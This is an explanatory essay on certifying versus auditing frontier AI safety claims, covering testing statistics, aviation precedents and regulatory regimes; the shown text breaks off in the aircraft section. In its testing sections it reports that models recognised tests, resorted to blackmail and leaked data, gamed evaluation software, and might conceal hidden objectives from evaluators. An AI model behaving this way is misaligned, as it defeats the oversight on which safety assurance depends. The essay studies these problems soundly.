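# Certifying AI Systems as Safe versus Making AI Safety Claims Auditable

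## What certification and auditing each assert

Certification and auditing help people outside an organisation gain confidence in something they cannot easily inspect. A certifier judges a product, process or company against a written standard and declares that it meets the standard. An auditor examines what an organisation has said or done and reports whether the evidence supports its claims. Finance and air travel have long relied on such checks. Researchers, companies and legislators now propose both for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art.

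A government regulating AI safety can require a verdict on whether a system is safe, or it can require developers to write down their safety claims in a form that a qualified outsider can check. A verdict is only as reliable as the standard used to reach it. Checkable claims have a different weakness, because a claim can pass every check even when the system it describes should not be released.

### The vocabulary

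The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain a common vocabulary for this work, centered on the term "attestation". Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the official definition, in which someone decides that the evidence shows a thing meets specified requirements and issues a statement saying so. ISO and IEC call the statement a declaration if the maker issues it about its own product, and certification if an independent body issues it. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), published by the former world association of accreditation bodies, lists products, processes, systems and persons as the things that can be certified.

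Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment, according to Gaia-X's *Accreditation*. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, from the British standards body BSI, uses "conformity assessment" to cover testing, inspection, verification, certification and accreditation, whether the maker, a customer or an independent party does the work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act also requires a conformity assessment before makers can sell high-risk systems, and that an outside "notified body" carries it out in certain cases.

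A licence is a certificate that the law makes compulsory. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses "licensing" to mean mandatory certification before release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Its purpose is to provide assurance that stated information is accurate "and/or" that the organisation meets applicable standards. The "and/or" matters because an auditor can check whether a statement is accurate without any outside standard of safety, while a certifier can't begin until such a standard exists.

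### Five points of difference

Claim verification is the closest thing in the ISO/IEC system to an audit of a safety claim. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a set of guidelines for verification programmes, verification differs from other branches of conformity assessment because what it assesses must be a claim. The table compares verification with certification.

| | Certification | Audit of a claim |
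|---|---|---|
| Object judged | A product, process, management system or person | Information that an organisation has declared, with the records behind it |
| Standard used | Requirements that somebody published beforehand | The terms of the claim, sometimes with a law, a standard or the company's own policy |
| Document issued | A certificate, often with a mark or label | A report with scope, findings, reasoning and level of confidence |
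| Who answers for an error | The certifier for its decision, the maker for the product | The developer for the claim, the auditor for the opinion on it |
| When the result expires | At the end of a stated period | Normally no stated period: the result holds for the information examined at the time |

"Answers for" is a loose phrase, and the official vocabulary does little to make it more precise. A note to the definition of attestation, which Gaia-X reproduces, states that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If a hospital buys a certified model and suffers a loss, the certificate alone gives it no remedy against the certifier. Any remedy has to come from a contract or a statute, and the same applies to an auditor's report.

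AI makes the question harder because a model usually reaches its users through several companies. For example, one firm trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third runs the product for patients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group that favours certification, finds no well-developed scheme for determining which of these firms an auditor or certifier should approach about a given claim.

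Neither certificates nor verification statements handle expiry well. *ISO 17029 why verification and validation standards matter*, an explainer from the certification company DQS, notes that a certificate of conformity has a validity period. A verification statement usually has none; ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* guidelines treat it as a one-off and any later check as a new assessment. But an AI product's behaviour depends on much besides the model. Brundage and colleagues list the developer's instructions that precede every conversation, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can use, and the routing of requests among several models. A developer can change any of these at any time without touching the model. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting change configuration drift. A certificate may still have a year to run after the developer has replaced the configuration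 that the certifier tested.

### One statement, written twice

An invented case, numbers included, will serve throughout. A developer says that its safeguards keep a model from giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. As a certificate, the statement is short:

> Model M meets standard S.

As an auditable claim, it might run as follows:

> Model M, version 3.2, in the developer's public chat product with both safety filters on, gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by novices. A novice is an adult with no laboratory training and no biology education beyond secondary school. Help is meaningful if it would carry a novice past a step that they could not complete with an internet search. The evidence is the transcripts of 3,000 scripted attempts. Testers wrote the scripts to imitate novices and included publicly known methods of getting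 round filters. Two biosecurity specialists graded every transcript and found no meaningful help. The claim assumes that the scripts resemble what real novices would try, that the graders recognise meaningful help, and that the filters in the test were those in the product. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, the filters or the model's tools, or if anyone publishes a method that defeats the filters.

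The certificate has the great merit that a customs officer could act on it. However, its meaning depends entirely on S, so the reader has to know what kind of standard S is. A management-system certificate covers how a company organises its work, while a product certificate covers what it sells. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report notes that people often mistake the first for the second. If S is a management-system standard, the certifier has examined the developer's procedures but may never have prompted the model. The certificate would then be accurate but provide almost no information about biological weapons risk.

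The long version has the opposite trouble. A reader can see what the developer tested and what it took for granted, but nothing in the text settles whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. If ten thousand novices each made one attempt, the claim could be true and several of them could still succeed. (The 3,000 attempts are roughly what sampling statistics require for that threshold at 95% confidence, provided that the attempts are a fair sample.)

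The claim also combines two kinds of assertion. ISO/IEC (2019), the standard for bodies that check claims, distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim is truthfully stated, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. An auditor can verify whether 3,000 attempts took place and what the graders wrote down. The prediction that next month's novices will do no better than the scripts needs validation, and an auditor can judge only whether it is plausible. Most important safety claims contain such a prediction.

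### What makes a claim auditable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, is the best-known early argument for writing AI safety claims in this way. AI companies had by then published dozens of sets of ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies kept to them. The report proposed that companies make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Verifying a claim in this sense does not require mathematical proof, since most of these claims can only be shown to be more or less likely.

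Their own examples show why precision matters. One is a promise to follow the developer's specified data-usage protocols. An auditor with the protocols and the access logs could catch a developer breaking it. Another is that the developer will act in a way that aligns with society's interests, and it is hard to think of an observation that would force the developer to withdraw that claim. The invented claim about Model M is *specific* enough that two people who disagree about whether it is true would still agree on which model and users it covers and what counts as help.

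It is also *traceable* to its evidence. The 2020 report borrows from Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a method that engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence. The engineer breaks a claim into smaller claims and states the argument that connects each to a piece of evidence. The engineer must label any claim without support as an assumption. For Model M, the transcripts support the smaller claim that the filters held in 3,000 attempts, but no evidence supports the claim that the scripts resemble real novices. An auditor with two weeks and a limited budget can therefore focus on that assumption.

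To be *open to refutation*, the claim must specify a result that would count against it. Suppose the auditor writes 500 fresh scripts and gets meaningful help in five of them. That rate is ten times the stated ceiling, so the developer cannot reply that it only meant "generally robust".

The last condition is that the claim be *accessible to a checker*, though not necessarily to the public. A developer should not publish the transcripts in this case, for example. Brundage and colleagues proposed giving independent auditors privileged and secured access to such material. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency (how much information about a system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how it reaches its outputs). A model that is neither transparent nor explainable can still be auditable, as long as a qualified outsider can obtain the logs, the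 documents and the system itself.

Auditing can shape the claims it is meant to check, a problem that predates AI. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing in 1996 as "an active process of making things auditable". A developer who expects an auditor has good reason to make claims about things that leave tidy records. That favors scripted attempts over the work of real novices on a real project, which is what matters but doesn't leave such records. The 2020 report acknowledges in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that verification does not by itself align a developer's incentives with the public's.

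### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about Model M and deserve very different amounts of trust. Auditors in established fields deal with this by stating how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues note that they offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with reasonable the stronger. In financial work, a limited-assurance conclusion usually has a negative form (nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is wrong), whereas a reasonable-assurance conclusion is a positive opinion that the statement is right in all material respects. Programmes for checking other kinds of claims under ISO/IEC rules can also set either level, according to BSI's *Conformity assessment general principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies*.

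For the invented claim, limited assurance might mean that the auditor read the developer's test report, interviewed the people who ran the test, tried her own prompts on the model for a few weeks, and found nothing wrong. For reasonable assurance, she would want to rerun a sample of the 3,000 attempts, have her own specialists grade them without seeing the first grades, and compare the filters in the test with those in the product. Neither level of assurance is a guarantee. The public thinks an audit promises more than auditors undertake to do (the absence of fraud, for instance), a difference auditors call the expectations gap.

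The level of assurance is also independent of whether the findings are favourable. An auditor can have high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues make this point, then expand the two traditional grades into four "AI Assurance Levels". Audits at the lower levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Many of their co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of such work. Even so, the scale discourages overselling, because an auditor who adopts it has to state on the front page how little a few weeks' work can support.

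### Keeping to a policy, and having a good one

Developers make claims about themselves as well as about their models. They usually make the claims about themselves in a safety framework, a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025. It distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what its framework commits it to do, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks in question.

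Suppose the framework of Model M's developer says, "Before release we will test each model for biological risk and apply appropriate safeguards." A compliance reviewer asks to see the test and the safeguards. The developer produces forty textbook questions and a filter that a patient user could bypass in an afternoon. The developer passes the review because it has kept both commitments.

The reviewer in this example correctly found that the company kept a weak promise, and a more honest or more expert reviewer with the same brief would have to reach the same finding. Homewood and colleagues reasonably worry about a different problem, false results, in which a reviewer wrongly finds a company compliant, perhaps because she wants to keep a large client.

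They warn that vague commitments can set a low bar and that reviewing them can become box-ticking. They cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and a clause in Anthropic's framework under which the company "may" seek expert opinion before making final decisions. They suggest writing commitments with explicit triggers (if a test shows X, the company does Y) and translating each commitment into concrete controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The example lists five controls, including two designated monitors and a quarterly review of the threat model. Such controls make compliance far easier to measure, but they don't establish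 that the safety case is adequate, so a company could meet all five even if its safety case was wrong from the start.

Compliance reviews are still useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and a company might ignore a good framework, which only a compliance review would expose. But readers need to know which review a company passed to understand what the result means. An adequacy reviewer also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, as a certifier does.

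### The opening case for each target

Certification produces a decision that people can use without assessing the evidence themselves. A hospital manager, for example, will not read 3,000 transcripts and would not know how to interpret them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report compares this to the trust people place in a light switch or a stranger's coffee, which depends on standards, regulation and certificates that they never think about. Where the law requires a certificate for sale, certification also keeps a model off the market until the developer proves that it meets the standard. NTIA quotes a coalition of advocacy groups who want such a requirement, and records that OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Small developers see the proposal as a way to protect large developers from competition. The security firm Trail of Bits objected that legal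 definitions of AI are so broad that a general licence would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

A more basic problem is that nobody has settled what the certificate should certify. This objection carries particular weight because it comes from the Schwartz Reisman Institute report, which wants certification to succeed. The report asks what objectives certification is meant to achieve and who decides them, and it finds that early AI management standards leave it unclear whether a company should aim for safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments must settle this rather than standards committees. It also lists ways in which AI doesn't fit the usual methods of product testing, such as models that change gradually between versions and give probabilistic outputs. Until research catches up, it recommends workarounds like process analysis and ongoing surveillance.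 These are sensible, but they shift the certificate from the product towards the company's procedures, which most buyers won't think it covers.

Safety claims can start to be made auditable before people agree on how safe a system must be. A regulator who considers a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 reckless and a developer who considers it cautious can still agree on how to check whether the rate is really below 1 in 1,000. Brundage and colleagues expected verifiable claims to raise standards, since customers and policymakers can ask for more once they can see what they are getting. They also thought such claims would ease the pressure on developers to cut corners, because each could check that its rivals were not doing so.

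The weakness of auditing is that the developer chooses what to claim, and an adverse finding need not change anything. Among the options that Homewood and colleagues set out for companies, the "minimalist" response to a finding of noncompliance is to delay no action. Even if an auditor reports, at the highest level of assurance, that Model M's filters leak, the developer can still release the model. To prevent that, someone needs the power to block the release and a rule for when to use it.

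### Why the two form a range

Such a rule is already close to a certificate. Certification also depends on auditing. NTIA observes that an independent evaluation has to come before any certificate. Brundage and colleagues described in 2020 how regulators in some safety-critical industries grant a certificate of safety only once the argument in the maker's safety case satisfies them, so the decision to certify comes at the end of an audit of claims.

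Auditors eventually need standards too. Brundage and colleagues include in frontier AI auditing both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, and they consider a meaningful set of safety and security standards critical to this work. Verma and colleagues define auditability itself as the capacity to be assessed against predefined standards. Under their definition, the claim that auditability needs no agreed standard is true only for the narrower task of checking whether a statement is accurate, and even then someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful help".

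Real rules therefore fall at different points between a bare verdict and a bare claim. A maker's own declaration of conformity is a verdict that no outsider has confirmed. A compliance review checks a company against a standard that the company wrote for itself. The idea that Brundage and colleagues call live certification and deprecation falls near the middle. Under it, a certification stays valid only while its underlying assumptions hold, and drops to a lower status or goes back for review when something material changes. "Model M meets standard S" would then include the longer claim's conditions for lapsing, and a changed filter would put the certificate in question on the same day.

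## What testing can establish about safety

The claim was that Model M gives meaningful help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and the evidence was 3,000 clean attempts. A short calculation connects the two numbers. In the early 1990s, the same kind of calculation led researchers in the United States and Europe to conclude that nobody could show by testing alone that the most critical aircraft software was safe enough.

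### The limit that a clean test sets

Call an attempt a failure if it gets meaningful help out of the model. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. Each attempt then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

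> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 attempts and no failures, the limit is just under 1 in 1,000, so the developer had barely enough attempts. If one attempt had failed, the developer would have needed about 4,740 attempts in total to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a test of this size would find no failures at most one time in 20. This is different from a 95% chance that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To calculate that chance, an assessor would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model was to have a higher rate.

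More testing lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, but only in proportion to the number of attempts. After 10,000 clean attempts, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 remains possible. If the product then receives 10 million similar requests, anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures would be consistent with the test result.

### Why aircraft software outran its tests

A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would be intolerable in an airliner. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement for critical computers is the one for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of its many critical systems. But supporting the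 figure by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that failure rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

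Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. When they did this with data from an experimental program, the trend line reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Another is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, then two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But this calculation is wrong if the failures are related, as they were in an experiment Butler and Finelli cite. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others,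 so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the next one fail.

Suppose Model M sits behind two filters that each miss 1 attack in 1,000. Both could well miss the same attack, such as one in an obscure language, so the developer cannot assume that the pair misses only 1 in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Someone who needs it to run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand must, in effect, already believe before the test that it will run that long.

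Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software guidelines of the time, which were forerunners of today's DO-178C. The drafters had decided that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they set no numerical requirement and prescribed good practice and documentation instead. Society required a very low failure rate, but nobody could demonstrate it, so certifiers accepted something weaker. Butler and Finelli thought engineers must either relax the requirement or give up on measuring whether a system meets it, and they liked neither option.

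Some engineers were less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who follow a standard without measuring it may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, which depends on the system and the budget.

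A developer of language models can run more tests, because scripted attempts cost little and can run in parallel. A million is feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that when faster computers make more testing possible, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output was correct. Two biosecurity specialists can grade 3,000 transcripts, but not a million. An automatic grader could grade a million, but if it overlooks half of all failures, the true limit on the failure rate is twice what the formula gives.

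Many AI evaluators do not estimate the uncertainty in their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models, cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where the assumptions break

The limit of 3/n is valid only if the trials are independent, the test resembles real use and the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for a model like M.

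The limit on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers produced their 3,000 scripts by varying 30 basic tricks in a hundred ways each, and the variations on a trick succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 10. Attackers who adapt make matters worse because they learn from each refusal and share what works. Once one of them posts a successful method on a forum, it can be copied in the next thousand attempts. Even without adapting, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban note that the measured success of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, depends on how many attempts the tester allows. They want evaluators to fix that number in advance and report it.

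Updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, with no upper bound on the possible damage. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. They also cite evidence that in some large systems, after many years of fixes, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good. Model M's developer can replace a filter in an afternoon. Strictly speaking, the count of clean attempts then returns to zero, unless someone can show that the change was irrelevant to the claim. Ulurmak and Kurban propose tying evaluations to a specific version, which would at least keep readers from applying an old result to an updated product.

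Test conditions never match use exactly, even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for converting one figure into the other. A language model adds a new difficulty because it may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in October 2025. Models from several developers engaged in blackmail and leaked information when their goals conflicted with their situation, and the models distinguished test settings from real deployment. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a related problem reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which some models exploited the evaluation software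 or the visible test cases and left the actual task undone.

Evidence of this kind shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against reading the METR cases as estimates of prevalence, and they ask anyone who reports evaluation awareness to state the conditions and the denominator. Still, a little arithmetic shows how much it could matter. If a model recognises 99% of the scripts as tests and behaves well on those whatever it would do in real use, then only 30 of 3,000 attempts carry any information. The developer is back to a limit of almost 1 in 10, with nothing in the transcripts to reveal it. (The filters around Model M probably don't have this problem, since a simple filter treats a script and a real request alike. The model behind them might.)

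### Claims that something is absent

So far the claim has been about a rate, for which clean tests provide limited evidence. Developers and regulators also care about absence claims, which state that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or a dangerous capability. Tests can refute an absence claim more easily than they can confirm it. One transcript in which the model explains how to culture a pathogen is enough to show that it has the capability. If testers fail to elicit such an explanation, the model may lack the capability, or they may have used poor prompts or given it too few tools.

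Hidden objectives are even harder to test for, because passing may serve the objective. Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model that conceals an objective during evaluation produces the same record as a model without one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that Model M has a hidden objective. If the model would pass every test whether or not it had one, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%, however many tests there were. If concealment would instead fail in half of all test programmes, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5%. Behavioural tests are therefore informative when concealment is imperfect, but how much they should change the estimate depends on how well the model can conceal its objective, which the assessor doesn't know.

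Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing for bias, for robustness within stated bounds and for showing that a capability is present. They say that one of their main premises would fail if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, use the term *fragile assurance* for a safety claim that people treat as better supported than it is. They call a claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. Such a claim may still be true. The long claim about Model M would be fragile in the first way if the developer refused to let an auditor rerun the scripts. It would be fragile in the second way if the developer also said that the model "has no dangerous biological knowledge",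 because tests with the filters on cannot support that.

Their other term, the *audit gap*, is the difference between the access that a law or policy depends on and the access that independent checkers can get. They rank access from querying the model as a user would, to reading the developer's documents and examining some of the model's internal computations, to full access to the model and its training, and finally to checks by state bodies. They then compare the access that each law or policy implicitly depends on with the access that outside evaluators usually had in 2024 and 2025. They code the result green if checkers have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale.

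They coded 21 instruments, including 17 governmental or international ones from after 2019 and four for comparison. In their full table, sixteen are amber and three are red: one group of articles in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is part green because ordinary tests can check most of its claims. A United Nations resolution has no code.

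Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a matter of judgement. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the others. Their discussion counts four red rows, but their table has three. How they apply the scale is a deeper problem. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access code, behaviour plus documents, yet SB 53 is rated red and the Korean act amber. They explain SB 53's rating by saying that its catastrophic-risk claims cannot be verified at that level of access. That explanation is based on what the claims would need, but they define the gap by what the accepted evidence assumes. It also depends on their reading of the statute, since they count the absence of hidden objectives among the claims that SB 53 requires.

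Seth and Sankarapu reply that their overall finding holds even if the five most disputable amber codes change. They are right, but mainly because the finding follows from the argument that behaviour cannot rule out a hidden objective. The table adds little to that argument and won't persuade a reader who rejects it.

### Evidence from beyond the test

Assessors can add other evidence to a clean test. One way is to put prior knowledge to work without overstating it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that she can justify, for instance "I am 50% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000". The method then considers every complete set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and reports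 the least favourable conclusion. Write θ for her initial confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and b for the ceiling in the claim. After n independent clean trials, her confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

> θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For Model M, with b at 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 clean attempts, an assessor with a prior of 50% ends at about 94%, while one with a prior of 10% ends at 62% on the same evidence. The method shows how much of the conclusion comes from the prior, but it cannot supply the prior, and there is little to base one on for a new kind of model.

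Confidence based on failure-free tests is also sensitive to the assumption that test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that unless the assessor begins with enough confidence in the system, a growing run of tests without failures will eventually lower her confidence. This happens because an unreliable system can go a long time without failing if its failures come in clusters, and the longer the run, the more seriously a cautious assessor has to take that explanation.

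The prior might come from the track record of the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if those methods have produced n systems and all have succeeded, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is well short of certainty. The calculation also assumes that the next system is like the earlier ones, but frontier developers often change both the scale and the design of their models from one generation to the next.

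Industrial safety standards built on good practice have a further weakness, described in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022). These standards assign each function a safety integrity level and prescribe measures to match, but for software they do not specify how effective the measures must be. The strictest level has a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while machine-learning classifiers commonly err between once in ten and once in a thousand. Adler and Klaes conclude that developers should argue explicitly that their chosen measures are sufficient in the given case, a position close to making safety claims auditable.

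Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good practice supports a claim about the probability that a program contains no faults at all. Such a claim makes sense for a reactor protection system with a few lines of code, but it is not much use for a large language model, because we can reasonably assume that some harmful prompt will work on it.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, which avoids sampling. Littlewood and Strigini identify two limits. A proof can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For Model M, the description is the main obstacle. An engineer might prove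 that every answer passes through both filters before reaching a user, but to prove that no answer gives meaningful help with a weapon, she would first have to define "meaningful help" mathematically.

Evidence from a model's internals bears more directly on concealment. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while processing text, to detect a concept such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an experiment in which teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers give outside checkers the probe results, the effects of altering the relevant internal components,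 and evidence of whether those components appeared during safety training.

These results are promising, but a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 100,000 false alarms in 10 million honest responses. A probe must also learn from known examples of deception, and deception in a new model may produce different internal patterns. A model can represent more concepts than its internal representations have dimensions, so a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Developers could even train a model to produce the pattern that a probe detects. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, since checkers might replace fragile evidence from a model's behaviour with fragile evidence from its internals. They estimate that checkers could run probes inside secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that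 training sets), but could not yet run the full set of checks on models of 405 billion or more.

Another response is to rely less on the model. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear plants that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. Seth and Sankarapu discuss the AI equivalent, called AI control, in which the developer limits what a model can do so that the risk stays bounded even if the model has bad intentions. The safety claim is then about the surrounding controls, which testers can attack directly, but it does not establish anything about the model's objectives.

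### What a pass is worth

All these weaknesses in the evidence affect how often an unsound system passes an assessment (a false pass). Suppose that 80 of 100 AI developers are sound and 20 are not, and that 95% of the sound ones, or 76, pass. If the assessment is lax and 60% of the unsound developers also pass, that adds 12, and the probability that a developer with a pass is sound is 76/88, or 86%. If only 10% of the unsound developers pass, that adds 2, and the probability is 76/78, or 97%.

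Without any assessment, a customer who picked a firm at random would have an 80% chance of getting a sound one. A pass from the lax assessor raises that chance by six percentage points, but the assessor certifies 12 of the 20 unsound firms. The result also depends on how many firms were sound to begin with. If only half were, its pass would mean a 61% chance of soundness.

The same calculation applies to a certificate and a favourable audit report. The share of sound firms that pass matters to the firms, but the value of a pass to everyone else depends mostly on the share of unsound firms that pass. That share is hard to measure because it requires another way to find out which passing firms were unsound. For an absence claim, there may be no other way to find out until something goes wrong.

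### Claims no larger than their evidence

An auditor has no way round any of these limits. She cannot get more out of 3,000 clean attempts than a certifier could, and a model that deceives one will deceive the other. Writing a claim down in auditable form helps in just one way, which is that the developer can cut the claim back until the evidence covers it. If the scripts really were variations on 30 tricks, an honest version for Model M would be a good deal more modest than the original:

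> In 3,000 scripted attempts based on 30 publicly known methods, version 3.2 with both filters on gave no meaningful help. The developer makes no claim about other methods, users who adapt after a refusal, or the model's behaviour when it does not recognise a test.

A certifier could write a standard just as narrow, but the label "Model M meets standard S" would look the same whether S was narrow or broad. The modest claim may well be too weak to justify releasing the model, but a regulator who reads it can at least see that, and can ask for better evidence or refuse approval.

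## How other industries certify and audit

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, oil platforms and medical devices can refuse approval, and they had to decide what evidence to require long before anyone proposed certifying a language model. Auditors of company accounts have no such power, but investors still rely on them. The table compares these regimes. Entries describe US practice unless otherwise noted.

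| Regime | What the company documents | Who checks | What the checker issues | What a change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Design, tests and calculations that show compliance with published rules | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the maker's own staff | Type certificate, normally with no end date | Approval of the change, or a new certificate if it is very extensive |
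| Reactors and oil platforms (Britain) | A safety case for the particular site or installation | A state regulator | Permission to operate | A revised case, with the regulator's agreement if the change is important |
| Medical devices, premarket approval | Clinical and laboratory evidence | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Approval | A supplement to the application |
| Medical devices, 510(k) | A comparison with a device already on sale | FDA | Clearance | A new comparison, if the change could significantly affect safety |
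| Medical devices (Europe) | Technical file and quality system | A private "notified body" | Certificate for up to five years | The notified body's approval, if the change is substantial |
| Security products (Common Criteria) | The vendor's own security claims | A licensed laboratory, then a national body | Certificate for one version | A maintenance report or a new evaluation |
| Company accounts | Financial statements | A private accounting firm | An opinion | A new audit every year in any case |

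### Aircraft

A type certificate approves a design, such as that of an airliner model. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the applicant must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. After examining the design and completing the tests and inspections, the FAA must also find that the design meets those requirements.

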